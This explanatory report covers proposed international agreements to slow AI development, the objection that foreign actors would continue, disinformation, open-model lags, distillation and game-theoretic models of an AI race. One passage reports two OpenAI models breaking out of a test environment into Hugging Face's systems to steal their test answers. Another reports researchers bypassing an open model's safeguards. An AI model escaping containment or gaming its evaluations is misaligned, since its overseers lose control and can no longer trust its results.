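# International agreements to slow AI development: whether they could be enforced, and what they would do to disinformation

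## Slowdown agreements and the objection that foreign actors would carry on

An international agreement to slow AI development would commit countries to limiting how fast, or how far, AI capabilities advance. No countries have signed one, but support for the idea has grown well beyond the open letters where it began. In 2026, the heads of several of the largest American AI companies said publicly that development should slow, and more than a thousand people who work at such companies asked the US government to help build the means of slowing it internationally.

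A common objection to slowdown agreements is that AI research is international, so nobody could enforce them, and foreign actors, including those who spread disinformation, would carry on as before. This foreign-actor objection combines several claims, some of which could be true even if others are false.

### What counts as a slowdown agreement

The parties to a slowdown agreement are countries. That sets it apart from a number of other things that people also call a pause.

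A pause by one company, an industry pledge or a national law would place no obligation on developers abroad. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model (one of the most capable models existing at the time) to improve the next one. Anthropic would also delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, as Parekh (2026) reported in *AI*. Anthropic is held to both promises only by its own word. If several companies made matching promises, competitors that had not joined them would remain free to continue. A national law binds every developer in one country. Amodei wants a law requiring a waiting period like Anthropic's, but lasting 60 to 90 days. His *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay on American regulation, also concerns national law.

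A permanent ban differs in another way: it has no end. A slowdown sets a pace, or stops work until some condition holds.

People use terms loosely in this debate. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, uses "capability restraint" for the general idea, whoever does the restraining. The most popular term in 2026 is "pacing". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses it to mean governing when AIs above a specified capability level get built, either in the United States alone or internationally. The group had earlier published a plan for an international effort, but suggests it may be better to begin with domestic regulation and expand from there. Someone can therefore favour pacing without having a view on whether China would keep a treaty.

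An agreement could limit the size of training runs, research, or the release and use of finished models. To limit training runs, it could set a training threshold, an amount of compute above which a run would need monitoring or be forbidden. Compute is the computing work that goes into a model, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Limits on research would restrict the search for better methods, whether by people or AI systems. Limits on release and use could, for instance, require developers to test a model before offering it to the public.

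Only limits on training or research directly slow the growth of capabilities. A developer barred from releasing a model can still use it in-house to build the next one. Alex Amadori, of the campaign group ControlAI, criticised Amodei's June essay on these grounds, arguing that the world needs to restrict the development of powerful AI and that restricting deployment is not enough. For disinformation, limits on deployment may well matter more, since a propagandist needs a model that someone has released, leaked or rented out. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware, cannot be recalled once released.

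Any slowdown agreement needs verification, so that parties can check on one another, and enforcement, to deter, stop or punish breaches. People who say that an agreement "could not be enforced" often mean that nobody could detect a breach, which is a complaint about verification. Countries that never join (non-parties) break no promise by continuing development, so inspecting or punishing them raises different problems from catching a party that cheats.

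### Disinformation and the letter of 2023

Disinformation is false or misleading content spread with intent to deceive. Misinformation is false content that people pass on without that intent. The same item can start as disinformation and become misinformation, as when an agency fabricates a video and a viewer who believes it sends it to her family. An influence operation is an organised and usually covert effort to change what a population believes or does. It need not involve false content, since a network of fake accounts can circulate genuine leaked emails.

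Researchers had connected language models to influence operations before anyone proposed an AI pause to the general public. OODA Loop's *Reducing the Risk of the Exponential Growth of Automated Influence Operations* describes a collaboration between OpenAI, the Stanford Internet Observatory and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The collaboration began with an October 2021 workshop of 30 disinformation researchers, machine-learning experts and policy analysts, and produced a report on how propagandists might misuse language models and what might hinder them.

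In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale technological risks, published an open letter that linked a slowdown in AI development to disinformation. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include all the key actors, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The first reason the letter gave was machine-made propaganda. It asked whether people should let machines fill their information channels with falsehood, then raised the loss of jobs and of control of civilisation.

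Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied within days that the letter had misjudged the danger. They argued that spreading false content is the hard part of a disinformation campaign, and that a model that writes more fluently does little for a propagandist who has no audience. If they were right, pausing the training of better models would have done little to reduce disinformation. Their argument is mostly about volume, however, and a more capable model might still write more persuasive messages or run the accounts that distribute them.

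The six months passed without a pause. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the question about a pause at that time was always "what would you do with the extra time?" Models of that generation could not act coherently as agents, and he thought them incapable of significant deception or manipulation, so studying them would have taught little about dangerous models. This judgement concerns safety research and does not settle whether the letter was right about propaganda, but it helps explain why the 2026 calls for a slowdown rest on different reasons.

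### What the 2026 calls asked for

*When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, set out Anthropic's position in June 2026. It discussed recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor. Favaro and Clark said this had not yet happened, though by May Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. They wrote that it would be good for the world to have "the option to slow or ..." frontier development. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so.

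A coordinated pause would require several well-resourced laboratories, in more than one country, to agree to stop under the same circumstances, and each would have to be able to check that the others had stopped. Someone would also have to decide what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who settles disputes. Favaro and Clark conceded much of the foreign-actor objection. They acknowledged that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, that their inputs have many ordinary uses, and that whoever continues in secret could take the lead. They cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that countries can verify limits on complex technology, but added that such regimes took decades to build and that there is not that much time with AI. One laboratory could pause immediately, but that would mostly change which laboratory was ahead.

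The Irish Times (2026), carrying a Reuters story, summarised this as a call for developers to establish a coordinated way to slow or pause. ControlAI published a post titled *Anthropic did not call for a pause*. Both are accurate, because Anthropic wanted someone to create a way to slow or pause but did not ask anyone to use it yet.

The staff statement of 28 July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), takes a similar position. It followed a security breach in which two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. One copy of the statement lists 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, and *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) gives a slightly higher count. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki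 and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Its only request is that the United States government support international work on the technical and institutional means to "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI systems take over the work of building AI. It does not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but want to be able to have one later, backed by a third party.

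Amodei went further on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. He argued this because AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and because the Hugging Face incident had shown what a misaligned swarm of agents might do with greater abilities. He wrote that pacing means companies take adequate time to make models safe and outsiders confirm it, and that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

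His plan has three steps, each with its own conditions:

- Frontier companies give outside evaluators continuing access of the kind an employee has. Anthropic committed to this alone and at once, and Amodei called on governments to require it of the others.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
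- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of verifying compliance seriously.

Only the last of these could yield a slowdown agreement that includes China, and Amodei divided it into three possible deals, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He thought a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. Tests before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder to agree on. A "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be the hardest, though it is the only one of the three that would slow capabilities rather than restrict use or release. He defended the speed limit by analogy with Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side its deterrent. He wrote that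 going from extremely fast to somewhat fast "gives up relatively little strategic advantage".

Other AI leaders replied quickly but committed to much less. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that frontier development needed pacing and promised to admit independent evaluators on the same terms. He also welcomed federal safety standards and said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Elon Musk of xAI, who had signed the 2023 letter, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, said "the direction is correct" and that the details needed working through, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026). Musk and Hassabis made no concrete promises, and Altman's only new one, to admit evaluators, was part of the first step Amodei had proposed.

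The numbers were out by the end of November, and critics thought them tiny. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of full self-improvement from a critical capability level, in which case the waits would total 84 days.

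Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Amodei seems to believe a domestic slowdown could make the risks very small. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project think that would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international deal is probably necessary. They would pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate. They would resume only if the talks fail and China seems determined to race, and then as slowly as the competition allows. The importance of an international agreement therefore depends on how long it takes to make AI safe. If a year is enough, the leading country might use part of its lead to slow down on its own.

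Propaganda is now almost absent from these appeals. It is not in the text of the July statement, or in the list of risks that opens Amodei's September essay, which are loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption. Favaro and Clark mention it once, as one harmful use of much more productive AI. They describe influence operations that tailor manipulation to each individual, at a scale no human team could match.

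### The objection, premise by premise

David Bray, a former chief information officer of the US Federal Communications Commission, made this objection in 2023 in OODA Loop's *Why a Pause on AI Development Is Not the Answer*. Even if every American company agreed to pause, he wrote, "other countries would continue their AI research", which would make any national or international agreement less effective. He argued that capabilities spread cheaply, since Stanford researchers had spent under $600 refining an openly available model into one, Alpaca, that by his account matched an early ChatGPT model. He also argued that bans push work into secrecy, as when the powers that renounced poison-filled projectiles at The Hague in 1899 went on to use gas in the First World War. The Hague case is a fair warning about relying on promises alone, but it is weaker evidence about agreements with inspections,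 because the 1899 declaration provided for none.

In January 2026, eight months before he called for a slowdown, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that if companies in democratic countries stopped or slowed, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". He did not see how anyone could persuade them to stop without a meaningful enforcement mechanism. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, treated the September essay as a reversal of that view, but Amodei reversed himself only on slowing down. In his November follow-up, which Lifland quotes, he still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build it first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei answered the worry about China by saying that the United States has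 other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, recounts that President Trump raised the older objection in September, when he rejected pacing as a gift to China.

These people are mostly worried about national power. Only Bray sets the argument beside a case of disinformation. In 2017 fake comments flooded the FCC's public consultation on a disputed rule. New York's attorney general later found that 18 million of the 23 million comments were fraudulent. By Bray's account, companies working for one side produced about 8.5 million of them, and one or more teenagers encouraged by the other side produced another 9.3 million. The case fits the argument poorly, because the culprits were American and their software was, in his word, "primitive". Deception on this scale needed neither a foreign state nor an advanced model.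 The episode is not evidence of whether better models persuade people, because the comments only had to be submitted, not to convince anyone.

Written out in full, the objection runs:

1. AI research goes on in many countries.
2. No agreement could bind, or police, everyone who matters.
3. Countries outside the agreement, and cheats inside it, would therefore advance unimpeded.
4. Foreign disinformation depends on such advances.

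Therefore the agreement would not reduce disinformation, and might weaken only the countries and companies that obey it.

The objection's weak point is the phrase "everyone who matters", which covers the few actors with enough money and hardware to train a frontier model but, when the subject is disinformation, also includes anyone who can run a model good enough to write posts. This second group is vastly larger, and no treaty could police it. But the fourth premise assumes that propagandists are waiting for the next advance, and a propagandist who is content with a model he has already downloaded is not. The objection depends on treating a group too large to police as if it had the abilities of a few laboratories.

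Foreign actors might also not carry on unimpeded, because a country outside the agreement might depend on the countries inside it for chips, published methods or models to copy. One way to copy a model is distillation, which passes on some of its abilities by training another model on its outputs. The AI Futures Project argues that a slowdown in the United States would slow China as well. *America First*, a commentary prompted by the staff statement, argues that coordination is necessary only if China might otherwise overtake the United States, and that only one country can currently produce a frontier model. The strength of the objection depends largely on how long a follower takes to reach a capability that the leader already has, and on whether that lag would shrink once the leader slowed.

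Refuting the fourth premise would not make the agreement a remedy for disinformation, either. If existing models are good enough for propagandists, slowing frontier development gives foreign operators no new advantage, but it also takes nothing away from them. The first half of the conclusion would still hold, though for a different reason from the one the objection gives. The advocates of 2026 want a slowdown chiefly to keep control of AI systems, so most of their case would stand even if the objection were entirely right about disinformation. The second half of the conclusion, that only the law-abiding would lose, does threaten their case, and it rests on the second and third premises.

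| Step in the objection | What it turns on | Where the evidence comes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Research goes on in many countries | Who can build frontier models, and what followers take from leaders | How international AI research is, and what followers take from leaders |
| 2. No agreement could bind or police everyone who matters | Consent of rival states; detection of breaches | Whether rival governments would accept a slowdown; Detecting forbidden training runs; Detecting forbidden research |
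| 3. Outsiders and cheats would advance unimpeded | Penalties, denial of chips, and the lag | Dealing with cheats and countries that stay out |
| 4. Foreign disinformation depends on such advances | The models that operators use, and whether stronger ones persuade better | Which AI models foreign disinformation operations use; Whether more advanced models persuade people more |
| Conclusion: no less disinformation, and only the obedient weakened | The combined effect | What a slowdown would change for disinformation; What the evidence supports |

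## How international AI research is, and what followers take from leaders

AI research goes on in many countries, as the foreign-actor objection assumes, and researchers in dozens of them publish papers. But the United States and China release most of the notable models, and buyers in the United States alone have acquired most of the computing power that could train a frontier model. An agreement to limit training has to cover the countries where such training can happen, and there are few of them.

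How far a slowdown in those countries would also hold back developers elsewhere depends on how much those developers learn from the leaders.

### Papers, models and computing power

Publishing is the most international part of the field. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, attributes 17.8% of AI publications in 2024 to China, 11.1% to Europe, 7.6% to India and 7.3% to the United States. These shares are rough, since the survey covers only English-language publications and could not assign a country to 39% of them. Among the 100 most-cited papers of 2024, 46 had an author in the United States and 41 had one in China. In 2021, the numbers were 64 and 33.

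In Nextgov's *China’s AI surge exposes America’s blind spot*, Jürgen Wastl of Digital Science, a research-analytics company, makes the bolder claim that China publishes more AI research than the United States, the European Union and Britain combined. In Stanford's figures, Europe and the United States together are slightly ahead of China, so the claim depends on the database. Wastl also reports that China is the main foreign collaborator of American AI researchers. This supports the objection better than any national total, because much of the research has no single nationality.

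Models come from fewer places. Stanford HAI counts notable models using a list from the research group Epoch AI, which selects models that advanced the state of the art, are historically important or are heavily cited. In 2025 the United States produced 50 of that year's 95 notable models, China 30 and South Korea 5. Companies made 87, and OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together made 42. The top of the field is narrower still, with three American companies in the lead in October 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's general index of capability that month, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind.

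Computing power is the least evenly spread of all. Epoch AI estimates that the United States accounts for 72% of the AI compute acquired worldwide since 2022, and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Yam News (2026). China has about 18% of the chips but only about 10% of the performance, because its developers rely on weaker chips, partly due to export controls. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026), which also uses Epoch's data, counts three Chinese sites among the 60 largest.

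The shortage affects even successful Chinese companies. Moonshot AI unveiled its Kimi K3 model on 17 July 2026 and stopped taking new subscribers three days later because demand had overwhelmed its hardware. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that giving the model away could then make business sense, because other organisations can run Kimi on their own machines once Moonshot publishes the weights.

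So the first premise is true of research, half true of models and mostly false of frontier training. Even so, Chinese developers are only months behind, with perhaps a tenth of the world's AI compute.

### How many months behind

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculates that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models on public sale. He measures the lag from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high on an index that combines many tests. Claude Fable 5.1 was the first to reach Kimi's score of 337. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

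Such figures change daily. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and its lag has grown by a day every day since. Raschka finds that several flagship open-weight models since 2024 came out roughly two to six months behind: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, and 95 for Kimi K3.

Epoch AI's own averages are similar, putting the overall lag at three months in October 2025 and at four months for the period since January 2026. In cybersecurity, however, Barry found for Epoch in October 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier (*Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*).

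One reason for the difference is that followers catch up faster on some tasks than on others. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, showed this within cybersecurity alone. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short hacking problems and also tested them in simulated company networks. On the short problems, GLM-5.2 did about as well as a Claude model four months older. In the main simulation, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a Claude model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence because it has few of them. The lag had still shrunk from the six to ten months AISI measured through most of 2025. By December, AISI judged in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the gap had "broadly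 held".

Developers can also prepare for tests they can see. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, compared models on 17 benchmarks. Open models were four to six months behind closed ones on the nine benchmarks with public questions, and eight to ten months behind on the eight with secret questions. If test questions leak into training data, or developers tune their models to well-known tests, the public benchmarks understate the gap. The secret tests are probably the better guide to how a model will do at something unfamiliar. Even their results depend heavily on judgement, because the analysts have to decide how close two scores must be to count as a match. In a discussion under the post, the same DeepSeek model comes out anywhere from five to nine months behind, depending on which closed model it is compared with.

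All these estimates compare models that have been released. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The lag behind the leaders' private models is longer, by an amount that outsiders cannot measure.

Open-weight models are also an imperfect stand-in for foreign ones, since Amazon's are American and some Chinese developers keep their best models closed. But the overlap is large. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists ten key open-weight releases from January 2025 to August 2026, and nine are Chinese. Overall, a familiar kind of ability seems to become downloadable about three or four months after it first goes on sale, and the ability to do long or unfamiliar tasks after six to ten months.

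### How followers learn

Followers can learn from leaders by reading their papers, but this has become less useful at the frontier. Companies wrote 17 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2021 but only 6 of the top 100 of 2024, even as they came to build nearly all the notable models. Stanford HAI also found that developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of their leading models or of the training data. Chinese developers now publish much of the open work on how to build such systems, so American companies learn from them as well.

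People who change employers take with them knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. Data on this movement are poor. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. Its source does not cover China, so the figures don't show how many people carry know-how between the two countries. Theft is also possible, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) mentions the view that espionage could make any country's lead short-lived.

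Downloadable weights give followers much more than a paper does. Anyone who has them has the finished model and can adapt it by post-training at a small fraction of the original cost. But the weights do not include the means of making the next model, so a developer who only downloads will always be behind those who release them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of its training data.

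Distillation works even when the leader keeps its weights secret, because the follower needs only the closed model's answers to many questions. Stanford researchers used this method to make Alpaca, the cheap model that David Bray cited against the 2023 pause. They took weights that Meta had released and trained them on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. Distillation is cheap because the leader has already paid to find out what a good answer looks like. It also requires a better model to copy, and a new one each time the follower catches up.

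In February 2026, OpenAI told the House of Representatives' committee on China that DeepSeek was still trying to distil its models. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax that month of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Elon Musk and other critics replied that Anthropic had trained Claude on other people's work, and the company had agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books. This criticism concerns fairness and doesn't address whether the accusations are true. DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge in 2025, saying that it had not deliberately trained its R1 model on OpenAI's outputs, although the web pages it used might contain some.

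It is hard to say how much the copying helped. If an average exchange ran to 5,000 tokens (word fragments), the 16 million exchanges would total 80 billion tokens, well under 1% of the tens of trillions used to train a leading model. But developers would use such material in post-training, where data sets are far smaller and good examples matter more. Anthropic attributed most of the traffic to MiniMax and only about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, too few to explain much of what DeepSeek can do.

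Followers may be unable to copy some of what leaders know in any of these ways. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users, which a follower with few users would largely lack.

### GPT-2, and the value of knowing that something works

When a leader announces a result, its rivals learn that it can be done, even if the leader publishes nothing about how, so money they spend on trying is unlikely to be wasted.

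An early case is GPT-2, a text-writing model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI published a paper but held back the full model because it feared people would use it to write misleading news stories and other deceptive material at scale. It released larger and larger versions over the following months. In August, before the largest was out, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent master's graduates of Brown University, released their own copy of it, made with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released the original in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

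Withholding GPT-2 delayed public access to such a model by about six months, though people often cite the episode as evidence that holding a model back is futile. The two graduates who replicated it were following a published recipe for a model someone else had designed, so the episode doesn't show that they would have got there in 2019 if OpenAI had never built it. Copying a current frontier model would also cost more than the $50,000 that replication cost.

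Something similar happened in 2026 on a much larger scale. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete software attacks on its own, and gave access only to trusted defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that within about five months Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with strong abilities of the same kind. The researchers used simple techniques to get past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the US government's testing centre also judged GLM-5.3 highly capable.

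Copying is a less likely explanation here than it was for GPT-2. No recipe had been published, and Z.ai could hardly have distilled a model that was not on sale. It could have distilled OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which went on sale in late April and which AISI found had made a comparable jump. Still, Z.ai's speed suggests that Chinese developers can do a lot on their own.

### What happens to followers when the leader slows

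A follower progresses partly through discoveries it would make anyway and partly by learning from those ahead. As it catches up, it has less left to learn from them. A small model with invented numbers illustrates what this implies for a slowdown.

Let the leader gain *g* points of capability a year. Let the follower gain *a* points a year from its own work, plus *b* times the gap between them. The gap then changes each year by *g* − *a* − *b* × gap, and it settles where that equals zero:

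steady gap = (*g* − *a*) / *b*

Suppose a leader gains 12 points a year and a follower stays 3 points, or three months, behind. Because the gap is constant, the follower also gains 12 points a year. If 4 of those come from its own work, copying supplies the other 8 (so *b* is 8/3). If an agreement then halves the leader's pace to 6, the follower's pace barely changes at first, because it still has 3 points' worth of discoveries to absorb. After six months its pace is down to about 7.6. In the long run it falls to 6, half its original pace, and the gap narrows to 0.75 points.

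Suppose instead that the follower gains 8 of its 12 points a year from its own work and 4 from copying (so *b* is 4/3). An outside observer would see the same starting position. But the follower now catches the slowed leader after about ten months and passes it. It then has nobody left to copy, so it continues at 8 points a year, still a third slower than before the agreement.

| | No slowdown | Slowdown, *a* = 4 | Slowdown, *a* = 8 |
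|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's pace, points a year | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Follower's eventual pace | 12 | 6 | 8 |
| Gap | 3 | shrinks towards 0.75 | closes after about 10 months, then reverses |
| Time for the follower to get 12 points above the leader's starting level | 15 months | about 25½ months | about 20½ months |

The objection combines two separate fears. One is that the follower will overtake the leader, which happens whenever *a* is larger than the leader's new pace. The other is that the follower will continue at its old speed, which happens in neither case. If the leader stops completely, even the follower with *a* = 4 catches up in about five months, then moves at a third of its old speed. This should alarm someone worried about national power, but someone worried about how soon a dangerous ability exists anywhere might accept it.

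A foreign developer would be unimpeded only if copying contributed nothing to its progress, or if its own work sped up enough to replace what it lost. Its work could speed up if researchers and investors left countries that had signed, if a government outside the agreement took the opportunity to spend heavily, or if the developer used its existing AI systems for research. The model's weakest assumption is that *a* is fixed.

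The lag figures alone are not enough to determine *a*, as the two invented followers show, but they do set an upper limit. In AISI's tests of cyber abilities, which began in 2023, the best model has always been a closed one. Interconnects describes open models in general as in "perpetual catch-up". If followers could match the leaders' pace on their own, copying as well should have brought them level by now. So *a* is probably below the leaders' present pace. An agreement's designers would need to know whether it is below half that pace, which the lag figures do not establish.

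Some evidence suggests that *a* is fairly high. Chinese institutions contribute to two-fifths of the most-cited papers, and GLM-5.3 arrived quickly. China's small share of compute suggests the opposite, since original research at the frontier takes many experiments. The efficiency of Chinese models could support either view. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and that OpenAI used about eleven times as much for GPT-5, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's index less than six months later. Moonshot may have found better methods, or it may have been spared the search for them because OpenAI had already done it.

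Trends are no easier to interpret. Mozilla fitted curves to measurements of the longest task a model can complete half the time. That length doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, with the open models about 4.4 months behind. If both rates held, the open models would catch up in roughly eleven months. But a follower that has fallen unusually far behind will gain on the leader for a while even if it is mostly copying. Epoch's estimate of the overall lag also grew slightly between its first and second estimates.

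A better test would be whether the lag grows when copying gets harder. If American companies manage to shut out distillers and the lag then keeps widening, followers were relying heavily on those companies. If the lag barely changes, *a* is large, and the United States would soon lose its lead in a slowdown that leaves China out.

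## Whether rival governments would accept a slowdown

A slowdown agreement would need both the United States and China, since almost all frontier developers are in those two countries. By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents. According to American officials, their leaders had also agreed that humans should take part in any major military decision. Neither government had agreed to slow AI development, and President Trump had said repeatedly that he did not want to.

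A government has reason to keep racing while its rival slows down only if it thinks it would do better by racing alone than by slowing down together. The foreign-actor objection makes a continued race look inevitable because it rests on the assumption that each country gains by continuing, whether or not its rival slows down.

### The incentives, with numbers

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can model the problem simply. Two countries, A and B, each choose to restrain their AI development or to race. Each outcome has a payoff for each country, a number representing how much its government values that outcome. The numbers here are invented, and their order matters more than their size.

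Let mutual restraint be worth 4 to each country and mutual racing 2. A country that restrains itself while its rival races gets 0. The payoff in dispute is the one for racing while the rival holds back. If it is 5, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma (A's payoff comes first in each cell):

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

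Country A does better by racing, whatever country B does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if B restrains itself, and 2 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, although both would get 4 if they restrained themselves. Promises alone don't help, because each country would gain by breaking its promise.

If racing against a restrained rival is worth only 3, the countries are in an assurance game:

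| Assurance game | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here a country wants to do whatever its rival does. Suppose A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 4*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is at least as good as racing when *p* is 2/3 or more. Two governments that both want a slowdown will still race if each thinks the other is only 60% likely to hold back.

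*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five things that make rival developers more likely to cooperate, all of which can be represented in these tables. Trust raises *p*. The other four change the payoffs by increasing the value of mutual restraint, reducing the loss from being the only one to hold back, reducing the gain from racing alone, and worsening the result when everyone races.

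An agreement can change the incentives if breaches are likely to be detected. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma, inspectors have a probability *q* of catching a country that races, and the penalty is 2. Racing against a restrained rival is then worth 5 − 2*q*, which is no better than restraint once *q* reaches one half. With a penalty of 4, a one-in-four chance of detection would be enough, while with a penalty of 1, inspectors would have to catch every breach.

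Deterrence is fragile, though, if inspectors catch exactly half of breaches. If the same penalty applies when both countries race, racing against a racer is worth 2 − 1 = 1, which still beats the 0 for restraint, so a country that expects its rival to cheat will cheat too. Detection has turned the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, but restraint makes sense only for a country that is certain its rival will comply. If inspectors catch three breaches in four, a country needs to be only 50% confident of that.

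Repetition also helps, because a country can respond to a breach by racing from then on. Suppose payoffs arrive monthly and each month counts for 90% as much as the one before. A country that cheats gets 5 a month until its rival notices, and 2 a month after that. Keeping the agreement is then worth more than cheating if the rival notices within ten months. This holds only if the contest continues. If a ten-month head start would permanently decide it, as it might once AI systems do most of the work of building AI, the threat of racing later would not deter cheating.

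### What formal models of the race assume

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a level of capability, set by chance, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the winner's safety level, and an unsafe AI causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 for winning safely, 0 for a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e*, called enmity, measures how much a team minds a rival's victory.

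Suppose two teams know everything about each other, the leader is 0.2 ahead, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety below 0.2, which would give it at most a 0.2 chance of a safe victory. Letting the leader win is worth the same to the follower (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2), so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader had chosen 0.5, the follower would have gained by lowering its safety enough to win.

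In the model, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. When enmity is 1, a leader with a lead of 0.2 would have a safety level of only 0.2. This gives some support to people who want the United States to use part of its lead to improve safety without waiting for China. The model also implies that better relations between rivals reduce the danger even without an agreement on AI.

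Armstrong and his colleagues modelled an AI race and found that information can make it more dangerous. Suppose two teams each consider a rival's win as bad as a disaster (an enmity of 1), and their capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The chance of disaster is one half if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and two thirds if both know everything. Teams that know they are almost equally capable cut safety to almost nothing. This result weakens the case that openness alone would calm a race. But the teams in the model cannot sign agreements, and learning that a rival is keeping its promise is different from learning that it is close to winning.

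*International Governance of Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Richard Jordan and Robert Trager, compares ways of governing a technology with military uses. They argue that industry norms fail when the reward for a harmful act outweighs the disapproval it brings, and that competition between countries can weaken national standards. They think the only multilateral arrangement with a strong precedent is non-proliferation combined with rules on use. The United States and China might accept such a deal more easily than mutual limits because it would mostly restrict other countries, but for the same reason it might not slow either of them.

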